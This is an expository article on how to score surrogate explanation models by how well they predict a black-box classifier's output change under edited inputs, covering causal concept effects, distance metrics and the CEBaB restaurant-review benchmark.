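# Measuring whether a surrogate explanation model predicts how a black box responds to edited inputs

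## Surrogate explainers and the change they must predict

A surrogate explanation model is a second model, usually a simpler one, that imitates a machine-learning system too complicated to follow directly, called the black box and written N. A person reads the surrogate's rules or weights in the hope of learning why N gives its outputs. The best-known example is LIME, which explains one decision at a time. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) describes how LIME generates randomly altered versions of an input, labels each with N's output, and fits a linear model to the results.

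It is hard to check whether a surrogate is right about N, because nobody has the correct explanation to compare it with. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use measures of explanation quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They stress that an explanation people find plausible need not be faithful, meaning technically correct about the model. A person who sees a strange explanation also cannot tell whether the explanation method or the black box is at fault.

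One way around the missing answer is to have the surrogate predict something observable. An evaluator changes the input in one respect, runs N on the changed version, and measures how far the surrogate's predicted change in output is from the actual change. The same test works for any method that predicts how N's output will change for a stated edit. Such methods, including surrogates, are called explainers.

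### One review, five probabilities

*CEBaB* (Abraham et al., 2022), a benchmark of edited restaurant reviews, covers four concepts, which are properties of the text that a person can name and change: food, ambiance, service and noise. Each is positive, negative or unknown, where unknown means that the review does not express a view. In the toy example "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter," food and ambiance are positive, service is negative and noise is unknown.

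Let N be a classifier that turns a review into five probabilities, one for each star rating from one to five. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it returns 0.02, 0.08, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.25 for the lobster review, so that four stars is the likeliest rating. Now edit the food and nothing else: "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter." Suppose N returns 0.22, 0.46, 0.23, 0.07 and 0.02 for this edited input. Subtracting the original output from the new one, class by class, gives

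(+0.20, +0.38, +0.03, −0.38, −0.23).

This is the effect vector. Its entries sum to zero because the probabilities in each output sum to one. If the combined probability of four and five stars falls, the combined probability of the other ratings rises by the same amount.

An explainer receives the original review and the description of the edit, "food from positive to negative", and must predict the change in the probability of each of the five ratings. If it returns (+0.10, +0.25, +0.10, −0.25, −0.20), it correctly predicts that probability moves from the high ratings to the low ones but underestimates how much. A score for explainers must measure the difference between the predicted and actual changes.

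### Why agreement on real reviews is not enough

Comparing the surrogate with N on unedited reviews measures factual agreement. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) defines the fidelity of an explanation this way, as one minus its expected disagreement with the black box over the data distribution. Counterfactual agreement is the match between the predicted and real changes in N's output when the input is edited. A surrogate can have perfect factual agreement without any counterfactual agreement.

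For example, suppose N gives a 0.9 probability that a review is favourable if the food is good and 0.1 if it is bad, ignoring everything else. In the available data, restaurants with good food always have good service, and those with bad food always have bad service. A surrogate that looks only at service, returning 0.9 if it is good and 0.1 if it is bad, behaves as follows.

| Review | Food | Service | Black box | Surrogate |
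|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | good | good | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Natural | bad | bad | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| First review, service edited | good | bad | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| First review, food edited | bad | good | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The surrogate makes no errors on natural reviews. However, editing only the service leaves N unchanged, while the surrogate predicts a drop of 0.8. Editing only the food lowers N by 0.8, but the surrogate predicts no change.

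Collecting more reviews of the same kind would not help. Write food and service as 1 for good and 0 for bad, and consider every surrogate of the form

0.1 + 0.8 × (w × food + (1 − w) × service).

For any weight w between 0 and 1, this formula reproduces N on every natural review, because food and service are equal there and w cancels out. The surrogates differ only in what they predict for edits. Changing the service from good to bad lowers a surrogate's output by 0.8 × (1 − w) but leaves N's output unchanged, so only w = 1 is correct, and the natural data give no reason to prefer it. Real data are rarely this extreme, but the problem shrinks only gradually as food and service disagree more often. If they disagreed in one review out of twenty, the service-only surrogate would still match N on 95 percent of reviews, which many people would accept as a good imitation.

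Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that, for at least one black box, an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still leave out features that users would object to. They also give a more general condition for this, which essentially requires that the permitted features be enough to reconstruct the objectionable ones. To test whether such explanations affect people's trust, they built a bail classifier that used race and gender, and an explanation of it that left out both. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw this explanation than when they saw the classifier's actual rules.

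A surrogate can also point to a feature that the black box may not use. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US criminal justice. ProPublica's journalists approximated COMPAS with a linear model in which race was important, but this alone does not establish that race is important in COMPAS.

Both of these cases use observational data, but in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) could change the concept directly. They trained an image classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using training data in which 90 percent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 percent of the vertical bars were green. The network nevertheless ignored colour, and its prediction stayed the same when the researchers flipped a bar's colour. Yet TCAV, an explanation method that looks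 for a concept's direction in a network's internal representation, gave colour its maximum score of 1.0. TCAV is not a surrogate, but the same kind of correlation made its score misleading.

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prove a general version in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*. For any explanation that depends only on natural inputs, N's outputs on them and the concept labels, they construct a second data source and a second black box that produce the same observations. The explanation therefore stays the same, but the true effects of two concept changes swap order. The construction is artificial, since it adds a hidden common cause and lets the new black box respond to it directly, but it shows that natural data alone can't guarantee that an explanation orders the effects correctly.

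Some tests of factual agreement partly test how a surrogate handles edits. Shrestha and colleagues compute the root mean squared difference between a local surrogate's outputs and the black box's on 50,000 synthetic points around the input. Random perturbation breaks the correlation between features, so a check like this would expose the service-only surrogate if food and service were columns in a table. But each synthetic point differs from the original in many features at once, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of any one named change. A review also has no numeric value for "service" that a program could perturb.

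### The effect vector as a causal quantity

What the edit is meant to reveal has a formal name, the individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE. Abraham and colleagues define it with a simple story about where reviews come from. A person has a dinner, which fixes a state of affairs u. The dinner settles the concepts (the food was good, the waiter was rude), the concepts shape the text x, and N processes the text. The effect of changing concept C from value c to value c' is

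ICaCE = E[ N(X) | do(C = c', U = u) ] − N(x),

where E[ ] stands for the average over the texts X that could have resulted.

The do-operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, sets the concept to c' by hand while leaving its other causes alone. This differs from looking up reviews in which the concept happens to equal c'. In the constructed case, N's output is 0.8 lower for reviews with bad service than for reviews with good service, because the food is also bad in those reviews. Setting the service to bad by hand does not change N's output. Goyal and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bicycle classifier and photographs in which bicycles and cars tend to appear together. To test whether the classifier depends on cars, one can edit them out of the bicycle pictures and see whether its output changes.

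The formula takes an average because the same dinner could have led to many different reviews. This average also makes the ICaCE a theoretical quantity, because the diner wrote only one review, and nobody can observe what the same person would have written about the same evening with worse lobster. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) point out that this is odd for a neural network, which is deterministic and can be run as often as anyone with access likes. The network can't be run on the alternative review because that text is missing.

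The practical substitute is a single text x' that approximates the missing review, for instance one that a human editor produced. Running N on both texts gives the empirical estimate

N(x') − N(x),

which is the effect vector from the lobster example. The text x' that supplies the true change in a test is the reference edit. Its quality limits the quality of everything that follows, since any side effect of the editing ends up in the "true" answer. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid the approximation by generating both texts with a language model under a fully specified process. They hold every random ingredient fixed between the two versions, and the estimate then equals the ICaCE exactly, at the price of synthetic text.

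With a set D of such pairs, scoring an explainer M takes one more step. For each pair, compute the distance between the true effect vector and the predicted one, then average:

ICaCE-Error = (1 / |D|) × Σ Dist( N(x') − N(x), M(x, c → c') ).

The sum runs over the pairs in D, and |D| is the number of pairs. Lower values are better, and zero means the explainer predicted every change perfectly. Dist can be any distance between two vectors, and the usual choices account for the direction of the change, its size, or both.

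Toker and colleagues average first within each concept change and then across changes, and Gat and colleagues likewise report a mean over 24 changes (four concepts, with six ordered pairs of values each). This gives a rare change the same weight as a common one. Across the whole of CEBaB, 1,316 pairs differ in whether the food is negative or unknown, but only 208 differ in that way on noise. An error on a single noise pair therefore affects the average about six times as much as an equal error on a single food pair.

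### One review or the whole dataset

Goyal and colleagues, who introduced the causal concept effect (CaCE), were after a different quantity. Theirs is the average over all inputs,

CaCE = E[ N(X) | do(C = c') ] − E[ N(X) | do(C = c) ],

with no particular review in it. Given edited pairs, one estimates it by averaging the individual effect vectors for that change.

The ICaCE measures how N's output for a particular diner's review would differ if the food had been bad. The CaCE measures how much bad food changes N's output on average across diners. Abraham and colleagues report averages of this kind for a classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model. Changing the food from negative to positive raised the classifier's predicted rating by 1.90 stars, close to the 1.84-star increase in human ratings. The same change in service raised the classifier's rating by 1.42 stars but human ratings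 by only 0.98. Someone deciding whether to deploy the classifier would want to know that it overreacts to service, which a single review could not show.

Comparing average effects can also hide an explainer's errors. Suppose that spoiling the food lowers the chance of a favourable rating by 0.6 in one review and by 0.2 in another, and an explainer predicts a drop of 0.4 for both. Each prediction is off by 0.2, but comparing averages gives an error of zero because the two errors cancel. The ICaCE-Error measures the distance for each pair before averaging, so the errors cannot cancel. Goyal and colleagues preferred the average because it is more informative about a model's overall robustness. Abraham and colleagues chose the individual effect for their main score because they considered the most practical question to be why a model gave a particular output for an actual input.

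### Predicting the change or running the black box again

In practice, no reference edit exists when someone wants an explanation. As Wu and colleagues note, explainers therefore have to work from the original text and a description of the change. Explainers do this in two very different ways.

A predicting explainer never runs N on a changed text. One example is the S-Learner, a true surrogate that Abraham and colleagues adapted from research on treatment effects. It uses one model to extract the four concept values from the review, and a logistic regression, trained to reproduce N's outputs, to turn those values into star probabilities. To predict the effect of bad food, the S-Learner switches the food value to negative, recomputes the probabilities and subtracts the old ones. Its predictions come entirely from its own approximation of N, so they can be wrong wherever that approximation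 is inaccurate.

Wu and colleagues fitted their S-Learner with the default settings of a standard software package, which penalise large weights. When two concepts always agree, this penalty splits the weight evenly between them. In the constructed case, the S-Learner would therefore predict a drop of about 0.4 for spoiling either the food or the service, while the true drops are 0.8 for the food and zero for the service.

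Every surrogate in the sense used here predicts, because its own model stands in for the black box N on the unavailable input. Some other explainers also predict but are not surrogates, because they erase a concept from N's internal representation and read off the altered output without imitating N.

A querying explainer obtains a substitute text and runs N on it. Wu and colleagues tested this approach by having GPT-3, a large language model, rewrite the review to fit the requested change. The predicted effect is N's output on the rewrite minus its output on the original. Other versions search existing reviews for a match. Gat and colleagues illustrate the difference by changing service to positive in the lobster review. The rewrite is "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter.", while the match is "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." The match has the same four concept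 values as the rewrite but shares almost nothing else with the original.

Querying has a practical advantage because the substitute text does not depend on N, so the same rewrite works for any number of black boxes, whereas a surrogate must be trained for each. Gat and colleagues limit their study to such model-agnostic methods for this reason. However, calling a large language model for every explanation is slow and expensive, and they report that matching can be up to 1,000 times faster. But matching depends on what the stock contains. In the constructed case, no natural review combines good food with bad service, so a search for an exact match finds nothing. A looser search that requires only bad service would return a review with bad food too, and N's output would show the spurious drop of 0.8.

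Benchmarks compare both kinds of explainer by ICaCE-Error, but it measures something different for each. A surrogate's error reflects how well it has captured N's behaviour. A querying explainer runs N on its substitute text, so it cannot be wrong about N's behaviour on that text. Its error comes entirely from differences between the substitute text and the reference edit that affect N's output. In the food-and-service case, a querying explainer with a good rewriter would score well, but people would learn that N ignores service only by running the edits and examining the results.

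## L2 distance, cosine distance and norm difference

The ICaCE-Error leaves open how to measure the gap between the true effect vector and the predicted one. Abraham and colleagues report three distances, and Toker and colleagues still use the same three in 2026. Write a for the true effect vector of one edit and b for the explainer's prediction. The length of a vector, ‖a‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the dot product a · b multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The three distances are

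L2(a, b) = ‖a − b‖

Cosine(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

NormDiff(a, b) = | ‖a‖ − ‖b‖ |

L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two vectors. It is zero only if the prediction is right for every class. A prediction can be wrong in size or in direction, meaning which classes gain probability, which lose it, and in what proportion. Either error increases the L2 distance, so the distance alone does not show which one occurred.

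Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 0 if they point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Multiplying either vector by a positive number doesn't change the distance, so an explainer that predicts a shift of half a percentage point scores the same as one that predicts a shift of fifty points in the same direction.

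NormDiff compares the two lengths and ignores direction. Wu and colleagues define it as the "absolute difference of L2 norms", and Gat and colleagues call it the norm difference. The name is easy to misread as "normalised difference", which would be the error divided by the size of the effect. That measure would be zero only for a perfect prediction, but NormDiff is also zero when the explainer predicts the right amount of change in the wrong classes.

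### How the distances fit together

For a single pair of vectors, an exact identity links the three. Expanding the square of the L2 distance gives

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a · b).

Now subtract 2‖a‖‖b‖ and add it back:

‖a − b‖² = (‖a‖ − ‖b‖)² + 2‖a‖‖b‖ − 2(a · b).

The first term on the right is NormDiff squared. The other two equal 2‖a‖‖b‖ times the cosine distance, so

L2² = NormDiff² + 2 × ‖a‖ × ‖b‖ × Cosine.

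The squared L2 distance is the sum of a size error and a direction error. The direction error is proportional to the lengths of both the true and predicted effects, so a wrong direction adds little when the predicted change is small. L2 distance therefore penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. Suppose the true effect has length 1 and two predictions, of lengths 0.5 and 1.5, both have a cosine distance of 0.6. They have the same NormDiff, 0.5, but the L2 distance is 0.92 for the short one and 1.43 for the long one.

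An explainer can also lower its L2 distance by hedging, which here means predicting a smaller change. If the angle θ between the predicted effect and the true effect a is less than 90 degrees, L2 distance is lowest when the prediction has length ‖a‖ × cos θ. This is shorter than the true effect unless the predicted direction is exactly right. A prediction more than twice this length has a larger L2 distance than a prediction of no change.

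The identity does not hold for averages over a dataset, because the weight 2‖a‖‖b‖ differs from pair to pair and the average of a square is not the square of an average. Suppose two edits have true effects of lengths 1 and 0.1, and two explainers always predict the right length. One explainer is off by a right angle on the large effect and perfect on the small one, and the other is the reverse. Both have a mean cosine distance of 0.5 and a mean NormDiff of 0, but their mean L2 distances are 0.71 and 0.07. Readers therefore cannot compute a published L2 score from the other two. In the scores that Abraham and colleagues report for BERT, the S-Learner scores better than a matching baseline on L2 distance but worse on both other distances.

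L2 distance is never smaller than NormDiff for any pair, so the mean L2 distance is never smaller than the mean NormDiff. If the two means are almost equal, the direction term must be close to zero for nearly every pair, either because the directions were right or because one of the vectors was very short. For example, CausaLM, another explainer in the same benchmark, scored 0.76 on both measures when applied to an LSTM (an older type of neural network), with a cosine distance of 1.00. Together, these scores suggest that CausaLM predicted almost no change.

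### Four predictions for one edit

Suppose that N sorts reviews into negative, neutral and positive. It returns (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) for the original review and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the edited one. The true effect is

a = (0.5, 0.1, −0.6), with length √0.62 = 0.787.

Four explainers predict the effect of this edit. Prediction A has the right direction but half the true size. B has the right size but moves the lost probability mostly to neutral, whereas N moved it mostly to negative. C predicts no change. D is a tenth of the true size and points in exactly the opposite direction.

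| | Predicted effect | L2 | Cosine | NormDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.25, 0.05, −0.30) | 0.394 | 0 | 0.394 |
| B | (0.1, 0.5, −0.6) | 0.566 | 0.258 | 0 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0.787 | undefined | 0.787 |
| D | (−0.05, −0.01, 0.06) | 0.866 | 2 | 0.709 |

L2 distance gives the order A, B, C, D, from best to worst. Cosine distance gives A, B, D and cannot rank C. NormDiff gives B, A, D, C.

A and B swap places because each makes only one kind of error. A's direction is perfect, so its L2 distance is entirely a size error and equals its NormDiff. B has the same length as the true effect, so its NormDiff is zero and its L2 distance comes entirely from the direction term. That term is 2 × 0.62 × 0.258 = 0.32, and its square root is 0.566. In this case, halving the effect gives a smaller L2 distance than sending the probability to the wrong class.

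C and D swap places for a less sensible reason. D has length 0.079 and C has length 0, so D is slightly nearer to the true effect's length of 0.787. D scores better on NormDiff for predicting some change, even though it predicts a more positive review and N made the review more negative. Any nonzero prediction less than twice as long as the true effect beats C on NormDiff, whatever its direction. L2 distance ranks C above D because D's small change in the wrong direction puts it further from the true effect than predicting no change.

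L2 and cosine distance agree wherever both are defined in this table, but only because of the particular four predictions it contains. If A were shrunk to a tenth of the true effect, (0.05, 0.01, −0.06), its cosine distance would remain 0 while its L2 distance would rise to 0.709. A would then still be better than B by cosine distance but worse by L2 distance.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two measures rank-non-equivalent if, in at least one case, they rank two explanations of the same model output in opposite orders. They show that this is true of every pair among three established measures for explanations that score or select input features. One of the three, infidelity, is close to a squared L2 distance. It averages the squared difference between the predicted and actual change in a single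 output score over many perturbations of the input. The examples above show that L2 distance, cosine distance and NormDiff are rank-non-equivalent in the same way. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that choosing between such measures is not a neutral technical decision and needs to be justified by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

### Where the original output drops out

The true effect is N(x') − N(x). Many explainers build their prediction in the same form. They produce an estimate P of N's output on the edited text and subtract the real N(x), which they can obtain because the original text is at hand. Querying explainers work this way. So do the causal proxy models of Wu and colleagues, which are surrogates trained to output P directly. For all of them,

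a − b = (N(x') − N(x)) − (P − N(x)) = N(x') − P.

The original output cancels, and the L2 distance is simply the distance between the real and the estimated output on the edited text.

The S-Learner is an exception because it subtracts its own output on the original. Writing E for its regression model,

a − b = (N(x') − E(x')) − (N(x) − E(x)).

If a surrogate estimates the effect of an edit by subtracting its own output on the original text, the error in that estimate is its error on the edited text minus its error on the original, so errors that are the same on both cancel. Suppose a surrogate always gives five stars 0.1 too little probability and four stars 0.1 too much. If it subtracts its own output, its L2 distance is zero on every pair. If it instead subtracts N(x), the black box's output on the original, its L2 distance is 0.141 on every pair, including edits that N ignores. Neither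 choice is wrong, but a benchmark that ranks both kinds of explainer by L2 distance compares slightly different quantities.

Cosine distance and NormDiff depend on the original output N(x), because both use the separate lengths of a and b. Suppose that N returns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) on the edited text and the explainer estimated (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The explainer's error on the edited text is the same whatever the original output was, and so is the L2 distance, 0.141. If the original output was (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), both effects are large and nearly parallel, with a cosine distance of 0.016 and a NormDiff of 0.039. If it was (0.55, 0.35, 0.10), the true effect is (0.05, −0.05, 0) and the predicted effect is (−0.05, 0.05, 0). These have equal lengths and opposite directions, so NormDiff takes its best possible value, 0, and cosine distance takes its worst, 2.

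Subtracting the real N(x) can also give an uninformative explainer a low cosine distance. Suppose an edit changes N's output from (0, 0, 1), where all the probability is on positive, to (1, 0, 0), where it is all on negative. An explainer with no information about the edit estimates a third for each class. Its predicted effect is (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) and the true one is (1, 0, −1), so the cosine distance is only 0.13. This happens because when N(x) puts all its probability on one class, almost any other estimate lowers that class's probability, which is already a large part of the right direction. The L2 distance of 0.82 makes the estimate look much worse.

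### Effects close to zero

If either vector is zero, the cosine formula divides by zero. This is awkward because a true effect of zero is one of the most important things for an explainer to get right. For example, the service-only surrogate predicts a drop of 0.8 for a service edit that doesn't change N's output. With two classes, that prediction has length 1.13, so L2 distance and NormDiff are both 1.13, but cosine distance is undefined.

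To average cosine distances, an evaluator therefore needs a rule for pairs where the value is undefined. If every such pair is left out, an explainer could avoid difficult pairs by predicting exactly zero for them. It is fairer to leave out only pairs with no true effect, which are the same for every explainer, and to give a zero prediction on any other pair a cosine distance of 1, the value for a right angle. The score still doesn't measure whether an explainer wrongly predicts effects for edits that don't change N's output.

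Neural networks rarely return exactly the same probabilities for two different texts, so near-zero effects are a more common problem than exact zeros. Suppose a prediction is right except for an error of length 0.05 at right angles to the true effect. The cosine distance is 0.002 if the true effect has length 0.787, but 0.29 if it has length 0.05. For small errors, the cosine distance is roughly the squared error divided by twice the squared length of the effect, so halving the effect's length quadruples the distance. A stray word in the reference edit that changes N's output by a few percentage points can also raise the cosine distance, because it changes the direction of the measured "true" effect.

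Mean cosine distance gives every edit equal weight, however small its effect. In Abraham and colleagues' BERT classifier, removing a positive remark about noise lowered the predicted rating by 0.23 stars on average, about an eighth of the effect of changing the food from negative to positive. A direction error on a noise edit counts as much as one on a food edit, although it usually matters far less to anyone who relies on the ratings.

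### Two classes

With two classes, cosine distance loses its middle values. Since the entries of an effect vector sum to zero, a true effect is always (d, −d) and a prediction built from probabilities is always (e, −e), for some numbers d and e. Their dot product is 2de and their lengths are √2|d| and √2|e|, so

Cosine = 1 − de / (|d||e|).

The fraction is +1 if d and e have the same sign and −1 if they don't. The cosine distance is therefore either 0 or 2, and its mean is twice the share of pairs in which the explainer got the sign wrong. A mean of 1 corresponds to wrong signs in half of the pairs.

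L2 distance simplifies to √2|d − e|, and NormDiff simplifies to √2 times the difference between |d| and |e|. The two are equal when d and e have the same sign; otherwise L2 distance exceeds NormDiff by 2√2 times the smaller of |d| and |e|.

In the two-class version of CEBaB, the matching baseline of Abraham and colleagues had a mean cosine distance of 0.75 for BERT, which means it predicted the wrong sign in about 37 percent of pairs. Its mean L2 distance and mean NormDiff were both 0.19. Because these two agree to within rounding, the smaller of the true and predicted changes must have averaged less than one percentage point in the pairs with wrong signs. The baseline therefore mostly got the sign wrong when N's output barely changed or when the baseline predicted almost no change. The S-Learner had fewer wrong signs, with a cosine distance of 0.66, but a much higher L2 distance of 0.31.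 It is the better choice for predicting the sign for every edit, while the baseline is better for estimating the new probability accurately.

### Distances made for probabilities

L2 distance, cosine distance and NormDiff treat an output as an ordinary list of numbers. If the outputs are probabilities, an evaluator can also add the predicted effect to N(x) and compare the result with N(x') using a distance designed for probabilities. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, review ten of these distances and show that the choice can change the conclusion of an analysis. They advise checking whether a distance has an interpretation that suits the problem.

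Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It equals the largest error in the probability of any group of classes, so if it is 0.3, the predicted probability of "four or five stars", or of any other combination of ratings, is off by at most 0.3. L2 distance does not have this interpretation, and it penalises errors more heavily when they are concentrated in a few classes. The errors (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) both have a total variation of 0.2, but their L2 distances are 0.28 and 0.20.

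The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a prediction q from the true probabilities p is the sum over classes of p × log(p/q). It depends on ratios, so errors in small probabilities can change it substantially while barely changing the other distances. Suppose N's true output on an edited text is (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). One explainer predicts (0.90, 0.09999, 0.00001), which makes the third class's probability a thousand times too small. Another predicts (0.80, 0.19, 0.01). L2 distance is ten times larger for the second explainer, 0.141 against 0.014, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence is larger for the first, 0.060 against 0.039. The divergence may well be the better guide if the third class is "urgent medical case", but probably not if it is a one-star restaurant rating.

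The divergence is infinite if the explainer gives zero probability to a class to which N gives a positive probability, and it changes if p and q are swapped. It also requires valid probabilities. If an explainer returns the same average effect for every review, adding that effect to N(x) can easily make a class's probability negative, and the logarithm is then undefined. The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the first two problems by comparing p and q each with their average and taking the mean of the two results. It is symmetric and always finite, so its penalty for giving zero probability to a possible class is limited.

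These divergences are common in research on distillation, which trains a small "student" model to copy a larger "teacher". *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) recommends the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences for measuring how closely the student matches the teacher's probabilities. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence alongside top-label agreement, the share of inputs for which both models give the same class the highest probability. On unedited inputs these measure only factual agreement, but the same formulas also work on edited inputs.

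None of these distances takes into account that some classes are closer together than others. The Wasserstein distance does. For ordered classes one step apart, it equals the amount of probability that someone would have to move, multiplied by the number of steps, to turn one set of probabilities into the other. Applied to the four predictions above, with natural logarithms for the divergences, the alternatives give these scores:

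| | Total variation | Kullback–Leibler | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.239 | 0.066 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.405 | 0.093 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.60 | 1.002 | 0.231 | 1.10 |
| D | 0.66 | 1.425 | 0.287 | 1.21 |

The first three give the same order as L2 distance. The Wasserstein distance ranks B ahead of A because B confuses negative with neutral, the adjacent class, while A leaves too much probability on positive, at the far end of the scale. CEBaB's star ratings are also ordered, but L2 distance treats confusing one star with two the same as confusing one star with five.

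Top-label agreement checks only whether the explainer correctly predicts the most likely class after the edit. All four predictions fail, because N's most likely class is now negative, while A, C and D still give positive the highest probability and B gives it to neutral. The measure therefore can't distinguish a prediction that gets half the effect right from one in the wrong direction. It can also score a worse prediction higher. For example, (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) gets the label right and (0.44, 0.46, 0.10) gets it wrong, although the second has the smaller L2 distance (0.23 against 0.35).

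Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, object to measuring effects by label changes for a similar reason. They test whether language models' explanations of their own answers are more likely to mention an inserted word if that word had a large effect. A test based on the top label counts a shift from 49 to 51 percent as an effect but can miss a shift from 1 to 49 percent. In one example, inserting "gloriously" shifted a model's probabilities by a total variation of 0.21 without changing its answer. They therefore measure a word's effect by total variation, which they prefer to the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it gives less weight to shifts between very small probabilities. Using the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead gave qualitatively similar results. A follow-up, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), uses both total variation and the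 change of top label.

In these two studies, total variation measures how much N's own output changed, not how wrong a prediction was. It corresponds to the length ‖a‖, but uses absolute values instead of squares. For the review in the worked example, it is 0.6.

### Choosing a distance

Abraham and colleagues write that the best distance depends on the use and on whether direction or magnitude matters more. L2 distance is the natural choice for forecasting N's output without running N on the edited text, since it is zero only for a perfect forecast. Total variation serves the same purpose and is easier to explain to people who think in probabilities. If the classes form a scale, the Wasserstein distance is better than either. If a rare class carries most of the risk, adding the Kullback–Leibler divergence makes sense.

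Cosine distance suits someone who wants to know which outcomes an edit favours but not by how much, such as a developer checking whether praise for the service pushes a review towards five stars or only towards four. It is also the only one of the three usual distances that can fairly score an explainer whose numbers are on an arbitrary scale, since rescaling doesn't affect it. Because it is unreliable when the true effect is near zero, an evaluator should report it only for edits whose true effect exceeds a stated size, along with the number of pairs left out.

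NormDiff concerns sensitivity, meaning how strongly N reacts to a concept. That may be all an auditor needs to decide which of forty concepts to inspect more closely. But B had a NormDiff of zero with the wrong class, and D had a lower NormDiff than C even though it pointed backwards, so a low NormDiff is weak evidence of a good explanation unless L2 or cosine distance is also low.

Top-label agreement is suitable when people act only on the final label. For example, a bank might refuse a loan whenever N's most likely class is "default". An applicant who asks whether a higher income would have changed the outcome needs to know whether the label changes, so an error of 0.2 in the probability doesn't matter if the label stays the same. The bank's risk department sets interest rates from the same probabilities, so it would need L2 distance or total variation for the same model and edits.

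## How established explanation methods scored on edited restaurant reviews

Computing the ICaCE-Error requires pairs of texts that differ in one concept. Before 2022, researchers who compared explainers against known effects mostly relied on synthetic or simplified data. That year, Abraham and colleagues published the ICaCE-Error together with CEBaB, which contains pairs written by people. The first scores were for seven explainers that already existed or needed only small changes.

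### Building CEBaB

The collection began with 2,299 reviews from 2010, covering 1,084 restaurants on OpenTable, a booking website. In January and February 2022, Abraham and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to edit and label them. An editor received a review and a goal, such as making the opinion of the food negative or hiding any opinion about noise, and tried to leave everything else unchanged. The edits brought the total to 15,089 texts.

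Five workers then labeled a text as positive, negative or unknown on a given concept, and five workers rated the whole text from one to five stars. A label counted if at least three of the five chose it. One original review reads "The food was average, but the service was terrible." Three workers called its food negative, one called it positive and one couldn't tell, so the label was negative. After an editor changed "average" to "above average", all five called the food positive, and the majority rating rose from two stars to three. The majority label matched the editor's goal in 99 percent of edits. Workers agreed less often about the stars, with a majority rating for 88 percent of texts.

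CEBaB contains 9,768 pairs of texts that come from the same original review and differ in the label of just one concept. In some pairs, both texts are edits, for example one that calls the lobster terrible and one that leaves the lobster out, so the text treated as the "original" in a test may itself be a worker's edit.

All versions of a review stay in the same split of the data, so no test text is an edit of a training text. The training data come as an inclusive set of 11,728 texts and an exclusive set of 1,755, with one text from each group of related texts. Abraham and colleagues trained their black boxes on the exclusive set. A classifier trained on a review together with its edits could learn the effect of each concept by comparing them, which is not possible with ordinary reviews.

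The test set is also cleaner than real reviews because it leaves out ambiguous ones, where an explainer might have the most trouble. If any version of a review failed to get a majority label, the whole group of versions went into the training data. According to CEBaB's documentation, its creators made no effort to cover cuisines or regions evenly, and the only endorsed uses are research on sentiment analysis and the assessment of explanation methods.

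### The seven explainers

Abraham and colleagues explained four neural networks: BERT, RoBERTa (a variant of BERT), GPT-2 (an early language model from OpenAI) and an LSTM. They trained each to sort reviews into two, three or five classes, and repeated every experiment with five random seeds. None of the seven explainers learned from pairs of original and edited texts.

Approx, short for approximate counterfactuals, is the matching baseline mentioned earlier. It looks for an original review with the four concept values that the edited text should have, runs N on that review and subtracts N's output for the input review. A separate classifier estimates the concept values from the text, so Approx needs only the input review, the concept and its new value.

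CONEXP (conditional expectation) takes N's average output over all reviews with the new value of the concept and subtracts its average over all reviews with the old value. It uses only these two values and not the review's text, so it predicts the same effect for every review given the same change in value. It also does not separate the effects of correlated concepts.

Of the seven methods, only the S-Learner is a surrogate in the strict sense. It uses logistic regression to imitate N from the four estimated concept values. It receives the same information as Approx. Abraham and colleagues note that it is similar to LIME.

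TCAV trains a linear classifier on N's internal representations to separate texts that express an opinion about a concept from texts that don't, which gives a direction for the concept. Its prediction is how fast each class's score rises as a text's representation moves in that direction. TCAV receives the name of the concept but not its old or new value.

ConceptSHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For every combination of the other three concepts, it estimates N's output from the parts of the representation that correspond to those concepts, first without the concept of interest and then with it. It then takes a weighted average of the differences. Like TCAV, it receives only the concept's name.

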